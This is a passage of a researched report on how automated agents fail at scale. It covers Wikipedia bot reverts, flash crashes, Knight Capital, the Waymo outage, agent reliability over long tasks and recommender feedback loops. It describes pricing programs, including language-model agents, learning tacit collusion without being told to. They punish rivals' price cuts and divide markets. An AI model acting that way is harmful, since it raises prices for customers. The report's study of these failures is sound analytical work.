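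Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news service. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked their recommendations became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner but also changed the audience faster and shifted users' interests further. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. Selection increased these shifts only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy.

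The researchers tried rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from its own earlier actions. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation. They had built the effect of articles on users into that simulation, so its results can't show how strongly real recommenders change people. But the results do make it plausible that a company selects for long-term results when it keeps whichever version of an agent had the best month, even if it trained every version to consider only the next click.

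### Failure within a single long task

The accumulation formula also appears in a model of how language-model agents perform on longer tasks. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, compared agents' success rates with the time people needed for the same tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

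Under this model, an agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its half-life. The longest task it completes 80% of the time is about a third as long as the one it completes half the time. For 99% reliability it is about a seventieth as long, or less than a minute for an agent with a one-hour half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, reached 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise. Kwa and colleagues put the 80% limit at between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% limit across models, so the constant rate is at best a rough fit.

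Ord changed his mind in February 2026 and concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that success curves alone can't show this. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the rest have a half-life of 100 minutes. Lengthening the tasks from 10 to 20 minutes loses 22% of the successes, but lengthening them from 100 to 110 minutes loses only 7%. The failure rate is constant for each kind of task, but it seems to fall because almost all the remaining successes are on the easier kind. Ord's original paper mentions the same problem in a footnote.

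Zhao's solution is to run each task several times, which helps separate differences between tasks from changes within them. In data from METR, the organisation behind the original measurements, none of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising rate. In the newer release, that result disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks with directly measured human times. The method also relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and a rising rate could just mean that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for an agent.

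If the failure rate rises during a run, regularly restarting a long-running agent from a known state should help, but restarting brings no benefit if the rate is constant. These tasks involved no other agents, however, and failing a task is not the same as causing harm. Neither Ord's model nor Zhao's test justifies extrapolating from a few hours of programming to a year of deployment.

### When repair reduces the risk

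Operators usually find and fix faults when a system fails, so the risk per action can fall with time. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure more than tripled between the 40th and 130th failures, from 289 to 1,054 units. But achieving this took much more running. Total running time grew nearly twelvefold over the same period, from 6,380 to 74,364 units.

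Further testing yields less because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program whose failure probability had fallen to 0.0008 per input after six bugs were removed. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Repairs can keep the total risk low only if they reduce the failure rate quickly enough. The example agent has 0.3 expected failures in its first 30 days. If repairs halve the rate every month, the expected total never exceeds 0.6, and the chance that the agent ever fails stays below about 45%. If the rate instead falls to a half of its original value in the second month, a third in the third month and so on, the chance of at least one failure reaches 61% after one year and 80% after ten years, and continues to rise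 towards 100%.

Repair works well for mail loops, where the failure is easy to see and does little damage, and the same fix keeps working. Shared models can help because a common fault shows up sooner across a thousand copies, and one update corrects them all. Repair works badly when the operator misreads the evidence, as in the welfare scenario where people give up applying and the system counts this as reduced need. It is also a poor plan for harms so serious that even the first must be prevented.

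The fix itself may be faulty, and updating every copy spreads the new fault. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and that only a long run without failures can give confidence in the fixed program. If an owner updates the example agent every week, each version completes about 7,000 actions before the next one replaces it. Even if all of them succeed, that week alone can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 2,400 actions.

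## Statistical studies of bots and pricing programs

Records of systems already in use cover far more running time than any test. Wikipedia, for example, has logged its edits since 2001. Bots, which are programs that volunteers run to repair links, correct spelling and undo vandalism, made about 15% of all edits in 2014.

### Wikipedia's bots

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, used this log to study how bots treat one another. They collected about ten years of edits (2001–2010) from 13 language editions and identified 1,549 bots. They then counted reverts, which are edits that undo someone else's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. The results for four of the editions were:

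| Edition | Reverts of other bots, per bot | Share of bots' edits that reverted another bot | Share of bot pairs with a revert in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 104.6 | 0.2% | 46% |
| Portuguese | 185.0 | 0.6% | 57% |
| Arabic | 161.7 | 1.1% | 60% |
| German | 24.1 | 0.4% | 43% |

Human editors on the English edition of Wikipedia reverted other people only 3 times on average, less often than bots reverted each other. But bots edit much more than people do, and the share of people's edits that reverted another person, 7.9%, was higher than the share of bots' edits that reverted another bot. Bots on the Portuguese edition reverted each other nearly eight times as often as those on the German edition, but the gap is smaller per edit because the difference came mostly from Portuguese bots making more edits.

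Bots differed from humans more in how often they reverted each other in return and how long their exchanges lasted. Only 9% of the human pairs on the English edition had a revert in each direction. The typical gap between successive reverts by two bots was about a month, so an exchange could continue for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even simple bots designed to help get into "sterile 'fights'", probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate. They acknowledged that most of the conflict was between bots that maintained links between language editions, and believed it had ended after 2013, when a central database, Wikidata, took over those links.

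Geiger and Halfaker (2017) went back to the log and disputed this reading in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. Both had contributed to Wikipedia for over ten years, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs it. They collected 924,945 reverts between bots from seven editions up to the end of 2016, including 561,936 in encyclopedia articles, and looked at what the bots had been doing.

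One supposed fight between two bots concerned the page on relations between Japan and the United States. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the title. An older address for the page now led readers to a second address, which forwarded them again. Within five hours a bot called Xqbot pointed the old address straight at the new title. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot, which ran the same code, changed the old address back. This restored an earlier version exactly, so it counts as a revert. But both bots were doing the same job, and any disagreement was between the editors who changed the title.

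Repairs like this and maintaining links between languages made up 95.8% of the reverts in articles. In 93.9% of cases, the other bot never reverted back. The median revert came 62 days after the original edit, which suggests later maintenance more than conflict.

To classify so many reverts, Geiger and Halfaker searched the short summaries that bots leave with their edits for more than 60 patterns, and checked random samples by hand. They estimated that at most 4% of bot reverts in articles were real conflict, and considered about 0.5% a better estimate. The lower figure is based on 3,007 reverts that routine work did not explain and in which the same two bots clashed more than once on a page and within 180 days.

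These estimates also have weaknesses, since a method that relies on edit summaries could miss conflicts in which a bot's summaries are wrong. A bot called CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies of dead links, but a bug made it delete parts of the references. AnomieBOT kept repairing the damage, and the two reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on one page. Throughout, CyberBot II's summaries described its edits as "rescuing" sources. Geiger and Halfaker did catch this case.

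The percentages also depend on the period. Reverts between bots in English articles rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, when bots removed links that Wikidata had made redundant. This harmless clean-up lowers the share of reverts that were real conflict, but it came after the decade that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied, so the share in that decade may have been higher than 0.5%.

The claim that harmless bots can clash for years still holds, but such clashes are rare. Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematicians, wrote its links in an unnecessarily long form. FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. This lasted from April 2010 to October 2012 before anyone noticed, although the developers had no disagreement. In another case, an administrator told one bot to move a group of video-game pages to a new category but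 forgot to update the instruction that a second bot followed, so the second bot moved them all back.

Wikipedians had already spotted and resolved every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found, and the harm was small. Wikipedia requires approval for each bot's task, and any administrator can block a bot that misbehaves, so the low rate of conflict may not hold in places without such rules.

### Price jumps too fast for people

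Stock markets have no shared purpose like Wikipedia's, and their programs act much faster. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012; journal version 2013), by the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues, analysed 18,520 very fast crashes and spikes in US stock prices between 2006 and 2011. A crash was a fall of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, during which the price ticked down at least ten times without ticking up. A spike was a rise that met the same criteria in the opposite direction.

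The researchers compared these times with human reaction times. Even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to see that her king is in checkmate. The researchers argued that the market behaves abruptly differently in crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950. In their theory, people no longer take part at that speed, and the price depends on many competing programs.

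The durations show that nobody could have stepped in halfway through, but not that programs were reacting to one another. Suppose buyers have offered to buy 100 shares at $20.00, another 100 at $19.98, and so on in two-cent steps. Someone who sells 1,100 shares at whatever price is available will use up eleven of these offers. The price will tick down ten times and fall by 1%, which meets the definition of a crash even if a person placed the order and no program responded.

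*Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) attributes at least 60% of the events in its sample mainly to large orders of this kind. The rest could include chains of programs reacting to each other. Programs may also have contributed indirectly by withdrawing offers, which makes any large order move the price further.

Timing also makes fast events hard to count. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) examined half a second of trading on an ordinary day and found that trades appeared in the system-wide record after a delay, sometimes together with trades from different moments. These delays can affect a count that uses that record and depends on ten ticks in a row. The number of fast events could also grow simply because trading speeds up and the same ten price changes fit into less time.

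Johnson and colleagues' count is therefore good evidence that many sudden price jumps happen too fast for people to correct, but weak evidence for their explanation of the jumps. Testing the explanation would require knowing who placed and cancelled each order, which investigators tried to establish for the 2010 Flash Crash.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The two booksellers' programs on Amazon followed fixed rules, but newer pricing programs can learn their own, which raises the worry that they will learn to collude. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this in a simulated market with programs that used Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates the long-run profit from each possible price, given recent events. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and adjusts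 its estimates based on the result.

The programs consistently learned to charge more than they would have under competition. Nobody had told them to collude, and they had no way to communicate except through their prices. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. The result held when costs or demand differed between sellers, when the number of sellers changed, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

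An invented example shows why this works. Two sellers each earn $100 a day at a high price. One undercuts the other and earns $150 that day. The rival then cuts its price too, and the first seller earns $60, $75 and $90 over the next three days while prices recover. Compared with keeping its price high, the first seller gains $50 and then loses $75, so undercutting doesn't pay. If the rival had taken three days to respond, the gain would have been $150, more than the loss. Faster reactions can therefore support higher prices, even though they sound like tougher competition.

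However, high prices don't prove that this mechanism is at work. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, showed that simple programs that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices in a competitive market without any agreement or punishment. For example, a slow seller has little reason to cut its price if it knows that a faster rival will follow. Other economists have suggested that programs may settle on high prices through correlated mistakes they make while they learn.

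In a later policy article, Calvano and colleagues called algorithmic collusion a real risk but said that its seriousness was still difficult to assess. Experiments with simulated customers can't settle how serious it is.

### German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report price changes to a public authority within a minute, which gave researchers a rare chance to look for the effect in practice. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. According to the trade press, pricing software that learns became widely available in Germany in 2017.

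The researchers had no list of the stations that bought the pricing program, so they looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large those changes were, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

Comparing adopters directly with other stations could mislead, because an ambitious manager might both buy the software and raise margins. The researchers therefore estimated the effect from the share of each brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that head offices encourage adoption for reasons unrelated to any one station. As a check, they also estimated the effect from the quality of local broadband, which the software needs. The results were similar but somewhat larger.

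Margins rose by about 9% on average after stations adopted the pricing software. At stations with no competitor in their postcode, margins did not change significantly and the highest prices fell slightly. This counts against the explanation that the software simply predicted demand better, since that should have helped isolated stations too.

Pairs of local rivals gave the clearest result. Margins did not change when only one station adopted a pricing program, but when both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%, and prices rose by 4 cents, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. The rise began only about a year after both had adopted. Stations in these pairs also became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to match an increase. Assad and colleagues took the delay and the matching as signs that the programs had learned that undercutting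 is unprofitable.

The estimated size of the effect changed over time. In their 2020 draft, Assad and her co-authors found that margins rose by 28% where both stations adopted. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarised a later version that used four signs of adoption. They reported that about 20% of stations were adopters and that margins rose by roughly 15% overall, and by almost 40% where all of two or three local stations adopted. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gave 30% for the same kind of market in its summary of a talk by Ershov. The pattern was stable, and in the final version, published in 2024, Assad and colleagues still find that margins in these small markets rise only if every station adopts.

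It is harder to dismiss the objection that the study had to guess which stations had adopted pricing software. One supplier, a2i, told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany, although a trade magazine had announced its arrival there. The evidence on matching is also partly circular, because the study used a change in response time as one sign of adoption. This circularity does not explain why stations matched price cuts but not increases. Most adoption dates fall in mid-2017 and margins took about a year to move, so the data contain only about six months of the effect for a typical pair of stations.

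It is also unclear whether the software could have learned in the way Calvano and colleagues described. From its published description, a2i's program seems closer to a system that adapts to past responses than to one that experiments with prices. Assad and colleagues replied that even such a program could support cooperation where prices are public and the program can react within minutes.

Sweden's petrol market doesn't show the same effect. Records for 2021–2023 show which pricing program each station used and when, so researchers don't have to infer adoption. Only a handful of stations used AI, and their margins were on average slightly lower after they adopted it, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. Because so few stations adopted it, the Swedish data reveal little about towns where every station uses such software.

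### Language-model pricing agents

Q-learning programs often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes these as practical barriers that language-model agents avoid. Such an agent is already trained, and a shop owner can instruct it in ordinary language.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pricing agents based on large language models compete in simulated markets with few sellers. In the latest version, from August 2026, they report that the agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being instructed to do so. Their analysis of the models' behaviour suggested that concern about starting a price war was one cause. The result also held in auctions.

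Small differences in the wording of a pricing program's instructions, even in phrases that seemed innocent, had a large effect on how far prices rose above the competitive level. An owner could therefore raise prices by accident with an instruction that no lawyer would question. The price increase in an experiment also depends on the experimenter's wording, so it can't be used to predict the increase at shops that write their own instructions.

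Agents may also avoid competing by dividing a market between them. Language-model agents did this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where they chose how much of several products their simulated firms would sell. If each product ends up with one main seller, customers lose the benefit of competition even though several firms are still in business.

Researchers disagree about how much of this would carry over to real markets. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites work describing collusion between AI agents as fragile, and a position paper arguing that the risk justifies certifying such agents before they make market decisions. Real sellers may use different models, have different costs and see different information, and new competitors can enter. Any of these could break up a pattern that two similar agents maintain in a small simulated market.

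Clark and Ershov report that, according to software developers, a large majority of the firms that buy pricing programs let them run without human intervention. That concerns older software, but it suggests that an experiment without a human supervisor isn't necessarily unrealistic, which weakens the common objection that people would step in. The experiments still lack real customers, and none of them can show how language-model agents affect a real market, as the German data did for petrol software.

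### Intent and the missing comparison

With three years of prices from 16,027 stations, researchers could detect an effect that took a year to appear. But they can't tell from prices alone why a program set them. The reason matters legally because, as Clark and Ershov explain, competition authorities usually look for communication between firms. In most countries, a company can legally adopt pricing software on its own, even if its program and a rival's then learn to keep prices high.

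Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test a program before its release by simulating a rival's price cut and seeing whether the program punishes it. This would reveal the program's rule more directly than market prices do. But if German stations needed about a year to learn this behaviour, a test before release could miss it.

Observational studies also can't show how the same market would have behaved without the machines. Assad and colleagues had to use other stations for comparison. If a brand's head office introduced the software and a new pricing policy in the same month, they could mistake the policy's effect for the software's. There is also no version of Wikipedia without bots, so nobody can compare the 396 wasted edits by AnomieBOT and CyberBot II with the broken links that volunteers would otherwise have had to find and fix by hand.

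## Accident investigations in markets and on roads

Accident investigators can often see more than the researchers who studied petrol prices, because regulators can obtain trading records and internal emails. US regulators reconstructed two stock market accidents this way, one from 2010 and one from 2012. Most of what is known about a third case, in which driverless taxis blocked streets in San Francisco in 2025, comes from the company that ran them.

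### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of it in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) traced the fall to a single large order. Staff at the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the report, and the commissions took no view on its findings.

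At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. The company was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it owned. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. It finished selling in 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, in which the company used a mixture of manual trading and programs that took price and time into account, had taken more than five hours.

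The weakness of this rule is that selling adds to volume. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and rarely hold much for long, probably bought the first contracts. They accumulated about 3,300, then reduced their holdings by about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. In those three minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, about 70 times that reduction. The selling program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. The economist Donald Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, read the report as describing a positive feedback loop.

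This loop is stronger when traders resell each contract more often. Suppose every contract the program sells leads to five trades in total. Each minute's volume then leads to 45% as much volume (0.09 × 5) in the next minute through the program's selling, and volume levels off at about 1.8 times its normal rate. Volume would grow without limit, like the booksellers' prices, only if each contract led to more than 11 trades. This calculation leaves out how traders react to falling prices, which probably mattered more on the day.

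Other firms bought the cheap E-minis while selling shares, or funds that track the index, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 E-minis, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders, and an auction set the price when trading resumed. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in the 13 minutes before the pause, and it rose 6.4% in the next 23 minutes.

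Many individual shares kept falling after the pause. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46 and at one cent a few minutes later, before returning to $39.51. According to CME Group, the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares, but orders then went to other venues that had fewer buyers and may not have coordinated with the New York exchange. CME Group had an interest in this explanation because the crash began on its exchange. The timing supports it, though, because E-mini prices were already rising when Accenture fell to one cent, more than two minutes after the pause.

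### The dispute over causes

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, examined trades from more than 15,000 accounts and classified 16 as high-frequency traders, the group many people blamed for the crash. In a 2014 revision, they concluded that these traders had contributed to the crash but had not caused it. When a price was about to move, the traders' programs often took the last few contracts at the old price. On a calm day that only makes the price move slightly sooner, but in a falling market it can push the price down further. The regulators' staff based part of their account on an early version of this analysis, so the agreement between the two is weaker support than agreement between independent analyses would be.

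The final version of the paper makes more cautious claims about causes. In it, Kirilenko and colleagues measured how the high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices on the three days before the crash, and found that the pattern did not change when prices collapsed. This matters for testing because someone who had studied these programs earlier that week would have seen much the same behaviour as in the crash.

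The main difference was the size of the sale. High-frequency traders and slower market makers, who also buy and sell throughout the day, together never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund company was selling 75,000. Keeping holdings small is sensible for a single firm because it protects the firm's money, but when every such firm reaches its limit at once, sellers have to find buyers elsewhere, at much lower prices.

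Neither a large order nor heavy message traffic was enough by itself to cause a crash. In the previous 12 months, traders had carried out two other single-day sales of E-minis at least as large. In a 2016 paper also called *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin compared the day with 9 August 2011, when the exchange handled its highest ever daily number of messages. Prices followed a similar path that afternoon, without the sudden collapse. These comparisons support the staff's view that the crash required both a nervous market and an order carried out unusually fast, but they are too few to prove it.

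In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the CFTC named another suspect when it charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing. Spoofing means misleading other traders by placing orders that one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao admitted that one of his programs kept several very large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that almost nobody could accept them. On the day of the crash, the program changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and they made up 20–29% of all offers to sell.

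Sarao also accepted a finding that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders, but it is less clear whether the imbalance mattered. Aldrich and colleagues found little or no relationship between large orders that far from the market price and later price changes. The program's orders were also gone by 2:40, just before the steepest fall, so they could have weakened the market beforehand but did not directly drive that fall.

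Aldrich and colleagues considered it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They conceded that other firms' programs might have detected his orders and withdrawn from the market, which nobody can now disprove. If that happened, deliberate misuse partly caused the crash, although the programs that reacted to the false orders were working as intended.

They also questioned whether the five-second pause caused the recovery. During the crash, reports of trades in a large index fund arrived later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label the trades as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea tentative, and the pause may still have been necessary for the reporting problem to clear. But because the two events were so close together,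 the recovery is weaker evidence for trading halts than it first appears.

Researchers can't rerun the afternoon of the 2010 flash crash without Sarao's orders or without the pause in trading, and they don't have the trading programs' code. They know when each trade happened and which accounts were involved, but they have to infer why the programs traded as they did.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

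The accident at Knight Capital began inside one firm, so its causes are much clearer. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the accident. Knight agreed to this order in a settlement, without admitting or denying the findings.

One of Knight's programs, called SMARS, took customers' orders, divided them into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It had an old feature called Power Peg, which used a counter to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. The accident developed over nine years:

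- In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
- In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.
- In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. It reused a flag, or yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg, and planned to delete the old code.
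- In the last days of July 2012 Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work.

None of these steps did harm at the time. The old code could cause harm only if someone set the flag on a server where the new code had not replaced it.

On 1 August, customers' orders arrived with the flag set. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it had no counter. Another part of Knight's system recorded the customers' orders as filled but did not pass that information to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

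Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Starting at about 8:01, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also combined positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large ones had come from. They lacked the timely information that Wiener thought an off switch required.

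Technicians then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, presumably because it was the most recent change. Orders with the flag now started Power Peg on those servers too. Undoing the latest update is usually a sensible first response, but here only the update had kept the old code inactive.

The harm also spread beyond the firm. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all the trades during the 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones.

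This was partly an ordinary fault, since sending a flagged test order to the eighth server would have revealed it. Testing the new code by itself would not have, because the new code worked. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the accident. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would have reduced the loss even if nobody knew that Power Peg still existed.

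Knight had already had a similar warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set real prices, a mistake that cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised Knight for making only changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

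### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Videos showed driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, as Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car requests confirmation before it goes ahead, a precaution Waymo introduced when it began operating. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

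An invented example shows how quickly a queue can grow. Suppose a control centre can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receives five, so cars hardly wait. If a power cut turns off traffic signals and raises the number to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that asks then will wait half an hour. Each car still does what its designers intended, and a test of one car at one dark signal would show only a short, sensible pause.

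Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first to free the rest. That is hard if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival could spend time on cars that are still blocked.

Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in groups. It then began to give the whole fleet more information about power cuts so that cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively", and promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for police and firefighters. The company said the confirmation checks had worked well in smaller power cuts but now needed to match the size of its operation. This is a case of drift, since the checks stopped suiting the fleet as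 it grew.

Waymo's account is plausible, but it comes from the company responsible. It also omits how many cars got stuck, how long they waited and how many staff were answering them, which would show how serious the failure was. The 7,000 successful crossings don't show that it was minor, because a few hundred stopped cars could still block many streets.

It is also unclear how much the changes will help in a different emergency. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as calling regulators "derelict" if they don't now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. His argument is strong because an earthquake could combine a power cut with damaged roads and poor phone connections, and information about power cuts would solve only part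 of that problem. With fewer requests for confirmation, people also check fewer of the cars' decisions. The update could therefore reduce congestion but slightly raise the risk of a collision, and driving records would be needed to find out whether it does.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The best-known theory of accidents like these comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he classified systems by two properties. A system is complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that operators don't expect and can't immediately understand. It is tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to step in. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because a mistake in one department rarely affects another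 the same day.

Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. Several small failures will combine in a way that nobody planned for, and the operators will not have enough time to work out what is happening. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not solve the problem, since each one adds parts that can interact.

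The theory fits much of what happened in 2010 and 2012. At Three Mile Island, the operators reduced the flow of emergency cooling water because an instrument reading led them to think the system held too much water. Knight's technicians made the same kind of mistake when they removed the code protecting them. In San Francisco, a safety measure caused the queue.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, gave a more hopeful answer. They studied organisations that ran dangerous, complicated operations with very few accidents, such as US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, had people check each other's work and encouraged staff to report small errors. In an emergency, the person who knew most about the problem could make the decision, regardless of rank.

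Knight's case supports this side of the argument. The firm had no second check and no emergency instructions for staff, and it habitually ignored small error messages. A firm run like an aircraft carrier would probably have caught the mistake before the market opened.

This answer is harder to apply to the Flash Crash. An aircraft carrier has one crew and one command, while the E-mini market had more than 15,000 accounts whose owners competed and kept their methods secret. Nobody could train them together or ask them to report their errors. Each firm could have been highly reliable by its own standards and still have stopped buying at the same moment as the others. Perrow's pessimism therefore seems better justified for markets and other groups of agents with separate owners than for a fleet or firm under one management, such as Waymo, which could tell all its cars to pull over.

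The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found dangerous near misses behind an apparently excellent safety record and concluded that Perrow's view fitted the evidence better. Critics of Perrow reply that his two properties are difficult to measure. If a complex system runs for decades without a disaster, his supporters can say that it was loosely coupled or that its accident has not happened yet. This makes the theory hard to test, although it is still useful for finding weak points.

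### Hindsight and missing comparisons

Case reports are best at showing how a harm happened. The number of failed trades would not have revealed that Knight's 2012 update depended on a counter the firm had moved in 2005. Such details also show which decisions could have prevented the harm, such as assigning a second technician or connecting a limit to the order system.

But knowing the outcome makes warnings look clearer than they were. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told an ending rated it as more likely than the others did, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know it. An investigator who reads Knight's 97 emails already knows which server was faulty. To judge the staff fairly, she would also need to know how many similar messages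 arrived on mornings when nothing went wrong.

Because of the same gap, case reports can't show how common these accidents are. Investigators looked into Knight because it lost $460 million, and nobody investigates a broker whose forgotten code never runs. Selecting cases this way can also make some causes look more important than they are. If most firms have unused code on their servers, finding it at the one that failed doesn't show how dangerous it is.

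## Simulations with populations of language-model agents

Researchers can rerun a simulation, but not a real event like the Flash Crash. Early simulations of language-model agents were short. Smallville, a virtual town that Stanford researchers built in 2023, covered at most a week of simulated time, and a 2024 project in the game Minecraft ran for four hours. In 2026 the company Emergence AI ran virtual towns for about two weeks.

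### A town of ten agents

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, each with ten language-model agents. In four of the towns, all ten agents used the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town had a mixture of all four. Every town had the same map, rules, tools, starting resources and agent roles.

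The towns had more than 40 places to visit, New York's weather and access to live news. Agents acted by choosing from over 120 tools, some of which worked only in certain places. For example, agents could vote only at the town hall. Each agent also had a log of past events, a diary and a record of its relationships, which persisted and grew throughout the run.

Each agent constantly lost energy and died when it ran out. Recharging cost credits. Every agent started with three and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. Agents could also propose laws, which passed with 70% support, or vote to remove an agent. The rules in all five towns banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

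### What happened in the five towns

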